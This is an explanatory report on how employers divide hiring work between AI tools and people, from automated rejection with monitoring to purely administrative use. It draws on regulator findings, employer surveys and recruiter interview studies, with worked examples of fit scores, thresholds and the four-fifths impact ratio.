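# How employers use human oversight and limits on AI in hiring decisions

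## Where AI and people sit in a hiring process

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) in hiring to write job adverts, search for candidates, score applications, conduct or summarise interviews, and arrange meetings. Human oversight means that people set limits on these systems, monitor their results, and can change or stop what they do. Some employers let AI reject applicants while staff monitor the results, and others have AI advise a recruiter who decides on each applicant. Stricter employers keep AI out of any step that decides who advances, or use it only for office work. In each case, the employer must also decide whether to buy or build the model.

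Much of what regulators know about where employers use AI in hiring comes from employers themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. All had volunteered, so they may not be typical. They mostly used automated tools early in hiring, before an applicant had met anyone from the company.

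### The hiring funnel

Hiring works as a funnel in which employers consider many people and hire few. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides the funnel into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. The study also examined the hiring software that interviewees mentioned and found AI functions at every step except the offer.

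In job design, a hiring manager decides what the job involves and requires. AI can turn a recorded conversation with that manager into a job description, a set of interview questions and a marking scheme for the answers.

Sourcing is the search for applicants. A recruiter advertises the job or approaches people who might suit it, and AI can search a database of CVs and suggest who to contact. Database search, which predates ChatGPT, was the most common AI function in the software that Surati and colleagues examined, followed by drafting job descriptions.

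At the screening step, the employer judges the applications and rejects most of them. AI can score and rank CVs and written answers. Some employers also ask applicants to play behavioural games or take psychometric tests, and AI scores the results.

At the interview step, AI can book the meeting, suggest and ask questions, and transcribe, summarise and score the answers. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers used tools to assess the language and tone of recorded answers and predict an applicant's personality type. The ICO saw no employer using biometric data, for example to detect emotions. A manager then chooses whom to hire and makes the offers.

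### Knockout questions, fit scores and thresholds

In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants 10 customer service staff and receives 1,000 applications. The ratio is realistic, since the ICO gives the example of an apprentice and graduate scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

The retailer's form opens with knockout questions, which some employers call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country and can work weekends. Answering "no" ends the application. This rejects 300 people and leaves 700. It doesn't require AI, because the software applies a fixed rule without assessing the person. For that reason, the ICO does not regard the result as a "decision". But if the retailer demands a qualification that the job does not need, it loses good applicants at a stage where nobody will look for them.

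The remaining 700 applicants each get a fit score, a number meant to show how well they suit the job. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical tool, in which an algorithm analyses written applications or skills tests and applies weights that the recruiter has set for certain features, such as adaptability. Suppose the retailer gives experience a weight of 50%, written answers 30% and a skills test 20%. An applicant with marks of 80, 60 and 50 scores 40 + 18 + 10 = 68.

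A threshold determines whether that score passes. If the retailer sets the threshold at 70, the applicant with 68 fails. If it had given experience 60% and written answers 20%, the same applicant would have scored exactly 70 and passed. Whoever sets the weights and the threshold, usually before the first application arrives, therefore has a large say in who gets an interview. In other tools, a computer works out some or all of the weights from data. Those are the tools that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers. With them, even the employer may not know why an applicant got 68.

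Some tools show red, amber or green instead of a number, which amounts to setting two thresholds on one score. Other tools show only a ranking, and the employer interviews as many people from the top as it has room for, however high or low they scored.

### One vacancy under four arrangements

In the retailer's case, 160 of the 700 applicants reach the threshold. They record answers to set questions on video, 40 of them go on to a live interview, and 10 get the job. The table keeps these numbers fixed and changes only who does the work. (In a real vacancy, a recruiter and an AI would pick partly different people.)

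| Step | Automation with oversight | Decision support | Low-stakes limit | Administrative-only use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job design | AI drafts the advert; manager approves it and sets the threshold | AI drafts the advert; manager approves it | AI drafts the advert; manager approves it | AI drafts the advert; manager approves it |
| Sourcing | AI finds people and invites them to apply | AI suggests people; recruiter invites them | AI suggests people; recruiter invites them | Recruiter finds people; AI sends the messages |
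| Screening (700 to 160) | AI advances or rejects | AI scores; recruiter decides on each applicant | AI puts CVs into one layout; recruiter decides | Recruiter decides |
| Recorded interview (160 to 40) | AI scores, then advances or rejects | AI scores; recruiter watches and decides | AI suggests questions and transcribes; recruiter decides | AI sends invitations and transcribes; recruiter decides |
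| Live interview and offer (40 to 10) | Manager decides | Manager decides | Manager decides | Manager decides |
| Rejected without anyone looking | 960 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Under automation with oversight, people work before and after the individual decisions. The hiring manager approves the criteria. A supervisor in the personnel department watches the pass rates and can pause the tool, move the threshold or reinstate an applicant who complains. The AI itself sends rejections to the 540 people who fall short at screening and the 120 who fall short at the recorded interview. Together with the 300 who failed a knockout question, that makes 960 people whose applications nobody at the retailer has opened. Spot checks change this only a little. If the supervisor reads 50 of the 540 screening rejections at random, each applicant rejected at that stage has about a one in eleven chance of having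 a person read their file.

With decision support, a recruiter sees each application and its score, and no rejection takes effect until the recruiter makes it. If the recruiter thinks the applicant with a score of 68 deserves an interview, they can override the tool immediately. In principle, someone looks at all 700 applications, but a recruiter who spends one eight-hour day on them has about 41 seconds for each.

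In one ICO case study, a manager trained to review every score starts with the "green" applicants and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, although a person clicked the button. If the retailer's recruiter works this way, the number of applicants nobody has properly considered rises from 300 towards 840, even though the retailer's written procedure still describes the AI as decision support.

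A low-stakes limit removes the score from screening. AI may suggest people to approach, put the CVs into one layout and propose interview questions, while the recruiter reads the 700 applications and can keep any of them from being rejected. It is hard to tell which steps count as low-stakes. Suppose the retailer lets AI sort the applications, reasoning that this only sets the reading order. If the recruiter finds 160 good applicants in the first 400 files and stops there, the sorting has ruled out the last 300 applicants without anyone reading their files.

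New York City's rule covers tools that produce a score, tag, recommendation or ranking for a candidate, but not software that merely transcribes or translates existing text. The city gives the example of an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews. That employer needs a bias audit (a comparison of how often the tool selects people from different groups) even though the tool acts early and does not make the final hiring decision. The employer would not need an audit for a tool that only schedules interviews.

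Administrative-only use is the strictest limit on AI. AI drafts the advert, answers routine questions, arranges the interviews and takes notes, and people make every judgement about applicants. The main weakness is in the notes. A transcript records what the applicant said, but a summary leaves things out, so a manager who reads only the summary knows only what the AI selected. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring partly for this reason. An employer that wants to maintain the limit can have the interviewer write the assessment and keep the AI's transcript for checking.

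### Deciding each case and supervising the system

"Human oversight" can refer to different jobs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses a common set of terms for them. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, as the recruiter does under decision support. A human on the loop watches the system and steps in when necessary, as the supervisor does under automation with oversight. With a human out of the loop, the system runs alone, as a knockout question does once someone has written it.

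*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction based on what the overseer examines. In real-time oversight, the overseer examines single outputs and can correct or halt one before it does harm. Systemic oversight covers results in bulk, often over days or weeks, and may lead to retraining or redesign. The paper adds a third type, compliance oversight, in which someone checks the system against regulations and contracts. At the retailer, for example, a recruiter could override a score of 68, an analyst could notice that people with career breaks have begun to score lower, and a compliance officer could make sure applicants receive the notices the law requires.

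The recruiter and the analyst catch different mistakes. A recruiter reading one file can see that an unusual job title hides exactly the right experience, which no table of pass rates would reveal. The same recruiter probably cannot tell that women are passing less often than men, because that appears only in the totals. So an employer that has one kind of oversight does not thereby have the other. Setting up the tool is different again. The ICO does not accept that choosing the weights gives a person a part in the later decisions, since it happens long before any real applicant appears. (The legal tests of human involvement are stricter than everyday usage in other ways too.)

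Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer must be able to recognise when something has gone wrong and have the control to act on it. Otherwise, the overseer is made responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

Even an overseer with full authority may simply agree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that this bias leads people to miss problems the system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. In hiring, a recruiter might pass over a strong applicant because the tool did not highlight the file, or interview a weak one because the score was high. People may miss the signs of an error, or may assume that the system judges better than they do. The strength of the bias seems to depend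 on the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the person accountable.

When the retailer rejects a strong applicant, that person takes a job elsewhere and the recruiter never finds out about the mistake. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because a weak applicant who reaches the interview will probably disappoint someone there.

### Low-stakes steps and low-stakes jobs

When an employer says it uses AI only where the stakes are low, it may be referring to steps in the hiring process or to types of job. In the first case, it uses AI for steps that don't affect anyone's chances, such as scheduling interviews, whether it is hiring a shelf stacker or a surgeon. In the second, it uses AI to fill junior, temporary or poorly paid jobs, so it might let AI do all the screening for shelf stackers but keep AI out of the search for surgeons.

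In this report, an employer applies a low-stakes limit only when it restricts AI to certain steps of hiring, rather than to certain jobs. Restricting AI by job often leads to automation with oversight for people at the bottom of the pay scale. The employers who spoke to the ICO used automated tools mainly for roles that attract many applicants and for graduate or early career roles. A mistaken hire may cost an employer less in those jobs, but a rejected applicant still loses a chance of work. The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, includes shortlisting and rejection among decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on candidates.

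### Who builds the model

An in-house model is one that the employer or recruitment agency builds or adapts itself. Building a model in-house doesn't determine what it may do. The retailer could build a scoring model and let it reject applicants, or build the same model and have a recruiter decide on each applicant. It could also build only a scheduling assistant.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, has used its own recommender system since 2023 to give recruiters a list of suggested candidates for each vacancy, according to Kaya and Bogers. Recruiters may use the list or skip it, and either way can search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. They remain responsible for whom they contact. Jobindex trained the system on candidates' past responses to being contacted, records that an agency holds but an outside software company may not. If Jobindex let the system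 contact everyone above a threshold, it would move to automation with oversight, even with the same model.

### Law, cost and bias

Employers weigh law, cost, and bias when they choose among these arrangements. The law may require a person to take part in a decision, or require safeguards when no one does. Costs include the software, staff time for review, and the price of hiring the wrong person. Bias can enter through the AI, the recruiter, or the way the two work together.

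The usual first check for bias is the impact ratio, which compares how often a process selects people from different groups. Suppose the 700 applicants whom the retailer's AI scored were 300 women and 400 men, and 60 of the women and 100 of the men passed. The selection rate is 60/300, or 20%, for women and 100/400, or 25%, for men. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 20% / 25% = 0.8. Where a tool gives scores without selecting anyone, New York City's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

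The figure of 0.8 matters because of 1978 guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the process puts a group at a disadvantage (EEOC, 2024). The retailer's ratio is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.79 if one fewer woman had been selected.

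The ratio is a rough signal, and a poor one when numbers are small. If the retailer hires 4 women and 6 men, the ratio for the process from scoring to offer is 0.89. One fewer woman and one more man would lower it to 0.57. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The ratio also does not show whether the process picked the people who would do the job best.

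The federal guidelines may not last. The Justice Department has concluded that they are unconstitutional, and the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action rescinding parts of them in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's own rule includes the impact ratio, so employers there would still need to calculate it for the tools the rule covers.

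## What employers say in surveys

Surveys give a rough picture of how common each arrangement is, but their results differ widely. In one survey of American hiring managers, a quarter said AI could screen out or reject applicants. In another, from March 2026, almost two-thirds of respondents said AI rejected people before anyone reviewed their applications. Professional bodies and public agencies report that far fewer employers use AI in hiring at all.

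### How hiring managers describe the AI's role

Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) is the survey that comes closest to the four arrangements. Resume Genius sells résumé-building software to job seekers. It used Pollfish, an online survey company, to question 1,000 people in the United States who said they were directly responsible for hiring. The report came out by early March 2026, but Pollfish probably collected the answers in 2025, because a later Resume Genius report presents some of the same figures as 2025 results.

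Of the 1,000 managers, 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring. They described its part in decisions as follows.

| What the manager said | All respondents | AI users only | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends or ranks, and people make all final hiring decisions | 32% | 41% | Decision support |
| AI gives administrative support only | 22% | 28% | Administrative-only use |
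| AI screens out some applicants by rules that people set | 19% | 24% | Automation with oversight |
| AI can advance or reject applicants with limited human review | 6% | 8% | Automation with little oversight |

Resume Genius's percentages almost certainly cover all 1,000 managers, not only those whose companies use AI. Resume Genius does not state this, but the four answers add up to 79%, the same as the share who use AI. Dividing each figure by 0.79 gives the shares among AI users, which add up to 101% because of rounding. By this calculation, about a third of the companies that use AI let it reject some applicants.

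The survey's answer options match the four arrangements only loosely. Resume Genius published the options but not the question. A manager whose AI screens people out "using rules set by humans" might use a fit score with a threshold, or only a knockout question. No option describes limiting AI to low-stakes tasks, so an employer that lets AI search for candidates but forbids it to rank applicants would have had to pick another option, probably administrative support.

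Only 35% of the managers said their company used AI to screen or rank applications, yet 57% chose one of the three answers in which AI ranks, screens out or advances candidates. Some of them may have been thinking of other hiring steps, since 23% reported using AI for early interviews and 21% for skills tests. Others may not have known exactly what their software did.

Resume Genius repeated the survey with 1,500 hiring managers in June 2026. Its *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found that 87% used AI in hiring and 58% used it to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier. The company warns that some wording changed between surveys and that the comparison indicates only the direction of change. The 2026 report also puts overall AI use in hiring in 2025 at 82%, while the earlier report put it at 79%.

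The June survey suggests that far fewer employers use AI only for administrative work. In a separate write-up, Resume Genius (2026) reports that 19% of respondents said their organisation did not use AI in interviews or to evaluate candidates. If 13% used no AI at all, only about 6% used it solely for other work, compared with the 22% who had earlier said they used it "strictly for administrative support". Employers may have moved quickly from scheduling to screening, but the difference is probably also this large because the 19% comes from a question about whether companies tell candidates that they use AI.

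### Rejection before a person looks

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) has the highest figures for automatic rejection. MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé software, used Pollfish to survey 1,000 people in March 2026. The company describes them as hiring managers in one place and as human resources (HR) employees in another. Of these, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions and 65% said it automatically rejected applicants before any human review.

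That 65% covers very different practices. In total, 26% of respondents said AI rejected between 1% and 25% of applicants, 25% said it rejected between 26% and 50%, and 14% said it rejected more than half. A company that automatically rejects one applicant in fifty for lacking a work permit would fall into the 1% to 25% group, and so would a company whose AI scores everybody and rejects a quarter of them. Only 5% of respondents said their AI rejected nobody.

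Forty-seven percent of respondents said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced, but those who didn't read the rejected applications were guessing.

In August 2025, Resume.org, another résumé company, also used Pollfish to survey 1,399 full-time US workers who knew about their company's hiring. Of these, 57% said their company used AI for hiring. Among those companies, according to the trade news site HR Dive, 35% rejected candidates on AI recommendations at any stage and 39% did so only at the initial stages. The remaining 26% required human oversight of every rejection. These groups made up about 20%, 22% and 15% of all respondents.

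HR Dive writes of companies rejecting candidates "based on AI recommendations", which could include a recruiter who reads a low score, agrees with it and rejects the applicant. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) describes the same companies as letting AI reject people without human review. If the second description is right, all of these companies automate rejections, but the first leaves open that some use AI only as decision support.

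These respondents' predictions are another reason to be wary of what they said about their companies. A third thought AI would probably run their entire hiring process by 2026, but in June 2026, only 18% of hiring managers in a Resume Genius survey used even AI-assisted video interviews.

### Professional bodies and official surveys

In February 2025, the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional body, surveyed 2,040 HR professionals from its own research panel. SHRM (2025) reported that 43% of organisations used AI for HR tasks, up from 26% in 2024. HR tasks also include training and other work with existing staff, although people often quote this rise as evidence about hiring.

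SHRM reports that 43% of organisations used AI in HR. It also reports that 51% used AI for recruiting, which must be a share of that 43% because it is the larger figure. About 22% of all organisations therefore used AI for recruiting. Within recruiting, 66% used it to write job descriptions and 44% to screen résumés. If those percentages cover only the organisations that recruit with AI, about one organisation in ten used it to screen résumés.

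SHRM repeated its survey in December 2025 and found AI in the HR functions of 39% of organisations, and in recruiting at 27%. The fall from 43% to 39% probably doesn't mean that employers stopped using AI. SHRM asked this time whether the HR function had adopted AI, which is a stricter test than whether it used AI to support some task. SHRM gives two sample sizes, 1,908 in the findings and 1,722 in the methodology.

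The CIPD, the British equivalent of SHRM, surveyed more than 1,000 HR professionals for its *Resourcing and talent planning report 2024* (2024). The survey put the use of AI or machine learning in hiring at 31%, up from 16% in 2022, according to Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*.

The lowest figures come from Switzerland. AMOSA, which studies the labour market for a group of Swiss cantons, surveyed 663 employers in November and December 2025. All had at least 10 staff and had hired someone in the past year. *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026) reports that 13% used AI in recruiting, rising to almost a quarter of employers with 250 or more staff. Most employers that used AI wrote job adverts with it (10.9% of all employers). Only 3.6% used AI to screen or preselect applicants, and 1.5% used it to support decisions. AMOSA says the sample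 is not representative, but the survey asked about specific tasks and AMOSA does not sell hiring software.

German employers also use AI more for writing job adverts than for assessing applicants. The staffing company Randstad and the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, surveyed 538 heads of HR in the third quarter of 2025 and weighted the answers by industry and company size. Among firms that already used AI in recruiting, 70% used it to write adverts, 33% to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to preselect applicants (Randstad, 2025). Large firms were about twice as likely as small ones to have AI analyse CVs (47% against 23%). The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, reports in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* that 18% of establishments regularly used AI in HR work in 2025 and another 7% were running pilots.

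The table shows survey results as shares of all respondents. The Resume.org screening figure and both figures for SHRM's February survey are calculated from the published percentages.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Any AI in hiring | AI used to screen applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Genius | 1,500 US hiring managers | June 2026 | 87% | 58% |
| Resume Genius | 1,000 US hiring managers | Published by March 2026 | 79% | 35% |
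| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US HR employees | March 2026 | 73% | 65% (automatic rejection) |
| Resume.org, in HR Tech Feed | 1,399 US workers | August 2025 | 57% | 45% |
| CIPD, in Onrec | Over 1,000 UK HR professionals | 2024 | 31% | – |
| SHRM | 1,908 or 1,722 US HR professionals | December 2025 | 27% | – |
| SHRM | 2,040 US HR professionals | February 2025 | 22% | 10% |
| AMOSA | 663 Swiss employers | November–December 2025 | 13% | 3.6% |

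Few surveys cover who built the model. The closest figures, from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), are for generative AI used for any purpose. In *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026), 90% of the establishments that used generative AI relied on publicly available tools. Some 16% had bought a model trained on their own data, and 6% had developed one themselves. In-house hiring models are therefore probably rare, at least in Germany.

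### Why the figures clash

Some of the gap between 87% and 13% reflects real differences between Switzerland and the United States, and the rapid rise in adoption between 2024 and 2026. Across the European Union, only 20% of businesses with 10 or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (2025). But even when SHRM and Resume.org surveyed the same country in the same year, one figure for AI use in hiring was more than twice the other.

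Respondents do not agree on what AI is. Most large employers manage applications with an applicant tracking system, a database that can also filter and rank. In a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, conducted before ChatGPT was released, over 90% of those with such a system used it to filter or rank applicants, as reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). Someone who counts this software as AI will report automatic rejection by AI, while a colleague who thinks of AI as a chatbot will not. In the earlier Resume Genius survey, 37% said they let their tracking system screen out applications by criteria they had set, but only 19% said that AI screened people out by rules set by humans.

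Employees' own use of AI tools causes similar confusion. Sapient Insights, a research firm, found that 31% of organisations used AI within HR processes in 2025, but 80% of HR professionals used AI tools for work, according to HR Tech Feed's *2025: the year HR stopped believing the AI hype* (2025). A recruiter who pastes a job description into a chatbot could reasonably answer yes or no when asked in a survey whether the company uses AI to hire.

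Survey results also depend on who answers. AMOSA surveyed managing directors and heads of HR, and counted small and large firms equally. A survey of individual hiring managers tends to include more people from large companies, which employ more managers and use more AI. In SHRM's December survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Because large employers also receive more applications, AI can assess a large share of applicants even if only a small share of employers use it.

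Age makes a difference too. In June 2026, 20% of the baby boomers in Resume Genius's sample said their company used no AI in recruitment, compared with 3% of Generation Z. Younger managers may work for different companies, or older ones may not know what the HR department has bought. (The sample included only 75 people from Generation Z.)

The résumé companies all recruited respondents through an online panel, where job titles are largely self-reported. This may inflate the figures, but it can't explain why Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume got such different results from the same panel company. Differences in their questions probably explain more of the gap. SHRM's panel also has limits, because SHRM did not weight the answers to match American employers as a whole.

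The surveys' sponsors have an interest in the results, and this affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in headlines. A company that sells résumé help benefits when job seekers believe that software screens their applications before a recruiter sees them. Companies that sell tests or AI interviews benefit when employers believe their competitors already use these products. SHRM sells courses on AI in HR. These interests don't make the numbers false, and Resume Genius published the relatively reassuring finding that people usually stay involved.

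The biggest problem in measuring human oversight is that the phrase "final hiring decision" is ambiguous. Suppose the retailer with 1,000 applicants lets AI reject 540 people at screening, and a manager later interviews 40 and chooses 10. If "final" means the offer, the manager can truthfully say that people make all final hiring decisions, even though AI rejected over half of the applicants before a person looked at them. So the 32% in the first survey is probably an upper estimate of how many employers have someone decide on every applicant. The Resume.org question about oversight of every rejection is a better test, and only 15% of all its respondents reported having that oversight.

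### Reasons for using AI or holding back

Employers use AI in hiring mainly to save time. In SHRM's February 2025 survey, 89% of those who used it for recruiting said it saved time or made them more efficient. Far fewer, 36%, said it cut hiring costs, and 24% said it made them better at identifying top candidates. Resume.org's respondents were much more positive, with 74% of AI users saying it had improved the quality of their hires. The basis for either group's answers is unclear. In SHRM's December survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

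Employers that don't use AI mostly see little need for it. Over half of the non-users in AMOSA's survey said they hired too few people, nearly as many wanted to keep the hiring process human, and 44% saw no added value. In Germany, 64% of Randstad's respondents rated the benefit of AI in HR to date as low or fairly low, and another 19% saw none. Non-users surveyed by SHRM most often cited not knowing what AI could do (67%), followed by technical concerns such as accuracy and transparency (49%), the loss of the human touch (42%) and a lack of resources (38%).

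Cost and data security are less common reasons for not using AI in hiring. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,084 organisations by TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests. The 30% that did not use AI in hiring gave lack of importance (44%), cost and complexity (32%) and data security (30%) as reasons. Only a fifth of AMOSA's non-users mentioned data protection, but 40% of large employers did. Large employers hold more applicants' data and are more likely to have a lawyer who asks how it is protected.

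Employers that already use AI cite bias and legal risk more often. Among AI users in Resume.org's survey, 57% worried that it could screen out qualified candidates, 50% that it introduced bias and 48% that it lacked oversight. Hirevue, which sells AI interviews and assessments, surveyed over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide for its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026). Their main concerns were biased recommendations (46%), legal compliance (39%) and what candidates would think (39%). Although 77% used AI at least weekly, only 41% trusted AI systems overall. If both figures cover the same people, at least a third of them regularly used AI without trusting it.

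These surveys mostly cover why employers use or avoid AI, and seldom why they let it reject applicants rather than only advise a recruiter. The law should be a major factor in that choice, but many HR staff don't know what it requires. SHRM found that 57% of HR professionals in states with AI rules affecting employment were unaware of them, and only 12% said they had adopted policies and practices to comply.

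## What recruiters say in interviews

In surveys, many employers say that people make the final hiring decision. Interviews give a better idea of what those people do before they decide. Recruiters mostly describe themselves as in charge, but many also say that AI writes the criteria, interview questions and summaries they base their decisions on. Some say they rarely check what it produces.

The most detailed account comes from Surati and colleagues, who interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. They searched LinkedIn for organisations with live job adverts and messaged 560 of their staff who worked in hiring and used generative AI. Of these, 41 expressed interest and 19 took part. The other three interviewees were an acquaintance of the researchers and two people whom participants referred.

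Participants received $50 for an interview of about an hour. The researchers asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire, because people tend to remember a specific case better than their general habits. They also worded some questions to make relying on AI sound normal, in case recruiters were reluctant to admit it.

The team labelled passages in the transcripts with codes such as "deference to AI". They began with 14 codes based on earlier research, added 67 after reading two transcripts, and then reduced the list to 54. Team members coded some transcripts separately to check whether they agreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

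This sample can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is, because everyone in it used generative AI and only 3% of the people messaged on LinkedIn took part. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. The researchers did not watch anyone work, so they relied on what participants remembered and chose to tell them.

### Who decides, according to recruiters

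One recruitment director with 27 years' experience said that his team doesn't use AI to make "real decisions in hiring". He uses Google's Gemini to transcribe conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and rubrics for scoring applicants' answers. He said the team doesn't have to do "too much beyond that".

A senior recruiter described an AI agent that screens applicants by itself. She said she can "almost blindly" move the 15% it approves to an interview, because they have "passed the bot". If the retailer with 700 applicants to score worked this way, 105 would get an interview based on the agent's approval. The recruiter still felt in control, since she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. The study doesn't report what happened to the other 85% of her applicants. If nobody read their applications, her company has automation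 with oversight, even if she thinks of the agent as an assistant.

Another recruiter called her office's screening tool "basically like a filter" that keeps her from wasting time. She trusts it enough not to double-check the candidates it removes.

These two accounts are weaker evidence than the ones about drafting and summarising. The study's appendix on commercial hiring software lists AI-led screening and candidate filtering among the functions that participants did not explicitly mention using. That may be because the first recruiter did not name her agent and the second used an internal tool. Either way, participants said much more about AI preparing decisions than about AI rejecting people.

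### Preparatory tasks that can change who gets the job

An employer with a low-stakes limit or administrative-only use would probably allow much of this preparation. Whether it should depends on the task.

Scheduling has the least influence, but an applicant can still lose a job if the system offers only a few interview times or closes a link too soon. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia, including 18 recruiters, between March 2022 and March 2023. Applicants normally had one to three days to complete an online assessment. One recruiter thought this deadline was a barrier for women with caring responsibilities, and a careers coach said it could be too short for someone changing medication. Routine messages can also affect who remains a candidate. The IT consulting firm Genpact says its chatbot, which answers questions and reminds people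 to finish their applications, raised completion rates by nearly 50%, according to Fast Company's *Messy, time-saving, scary*.

Note-taking matters more, because a transcript can be wrong. Sheard cites a 2022 statement in which Hirevue put its word error rate below 10% on average for English speakers in the United States, but at 22% for non-native speakers from China. In a 200-word answer, that is 44 errors instead of fewer than 20. Transcription has probably improved since then, but an employer would need to test it on the accents of its own applicants. (Two Australian recruiters had asked their suppliers about accents and received assurances without evidence.)

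A tool that takes interview notes can also select from them. One of the US recruiters said an interview tool was "completely just transcript only", then described asking it for everything an applicant had said about pay.

Hiring managers may see only an AI summary of an applicant's answers. A recruiter with five years' experience has an AI tool write these summaries and adds them to the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. The senior recruiter with the screening agent also has a bot select and summarise evidence on topics she chooses, such as experience with large corporate clients, and enters the result in the applicant's scorecard.

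Rubrics have the most influence because they apply to every applicant. The recruitment director said his team once used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it properly. The rubric's seventh item did not belong there, and nobody noticed until the team wondered whether they should have asked applicants about it. By then the item had distorted the rankings.

For example, suppose the retailer's rubric has eight items worth five points each, and one of them, experience of managing staff, is irrelevant to the job. Applicant A scores 28 on the seven relevant items and 1 on the irrelevant one, for a total of 29. Applicant B scores 26 and 5, for a total of 31. B gets the job, although A scored higher on the relevant items overall. A person gave every mark and made the offer, so the retailer could truthfully say that AI did not evaluate any applicants.

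Job descriptions can have a similar effect earlier in the hiring process. Another director said that AI finds patterns among the people his company has talked to, creates an "ideal profile", and uses it to write the job description and interview plan. HR professionals told a researcher at HIIG, a German internet research institute, that they use generative AI to write interview questions and work-sample tasks, and to tailor job adverts to the groups they want to reach.

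### Whether a person can check the source

Employers can reply that AI-written summaries and rubrics are only drafts. The hiring manager can read the rubric before using it, check the summary against the transcript or ask the applicant again. Some legal exemptions for preparatory tasks rest on a similar idea. People also wrote bad rubrics and incomplete notes before AI, and a manager who relied on a colleague's handwritten notes had no transcript to check them against. Surati and colleagues had no comparison group of recruiters working without AI, so their study can't show that summaries or rubrics have become worse.

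This is a good argument when checking is quick. Someone who knows the job can read a rubric in a few minutes, and one correction fixes it for every applicant. Summaries take longer to check. A 45-minute interview might produce 6,000 words, which take about 25 minutes to read, so the retailer would need nearly 17 hours to read the transcripts of its 40 live interviews. The summaries would save little time if recruiters checked them all this way, and recruiters may not have those hours. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers, where specialists said that people make hiring decisions in "time-poor settings" with little room for detailed reviews.

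Who checks the summary also matters. A recruiter who conducted the interview can compare it with their own memory in a minute or two, but a manager who only receives the file has nothing to compare it with and no particular reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Administrative-only use is therefore a real limit if it covers scheduling and transcription. Once AI writes summaries for people who weren't at the interview, it helps to evaluate applicants, even if the employer files the work under notes. Rubric-writing doesn't fit a low-stakes limit either, unless someone who knows the job goes through every item, because the rubric helps settle who advances. The interviews show how AI could change a hiring decision in these ways, but not how often it does. (Experiments on following AI advice measure that more directly.)

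### Where employers draw the line

Employers were already deciding how much to leave to AI before generative tools arrived. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted from June to September 2020 with 15 recruiters and HR professionals, most of whom worked in North America. Their employers used AI to search for candidates or to score tests, games and recorded interviews.

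Li and colleagues compared four employers that used AI assessments: an agency filling several dozen jobs, a large company filling fifty or more junior office jobs, a multinational hiring a few hundred interns, and another multinational hiring thousands of people for identical call-centre jobs. The more people an employer hired, the less its recruiters took part in evaluating applicants. An HR analyst at the company hiring interns said that staff rarely reviewed applicants in the bottom tiers. An HR consultant with a background in occupational psychology objected to this kind of cut-off and thought that scores should only add to what recruiters know. Li and colleagues suggest having someone evaluate a random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

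Recruiters who used AI to search for candidates had less control than they wanted. After one recruiter "liked" several Google employees in a search tool, it suggested only Google employees. Another avoided the AI suggestions by running her own keyword searches, because she had often hired people who were only a 75% or 80% match on paper. She noticed that the software was gradually removing the manual options. Employers can have recruiters search manually only if the supplier keeps those options.

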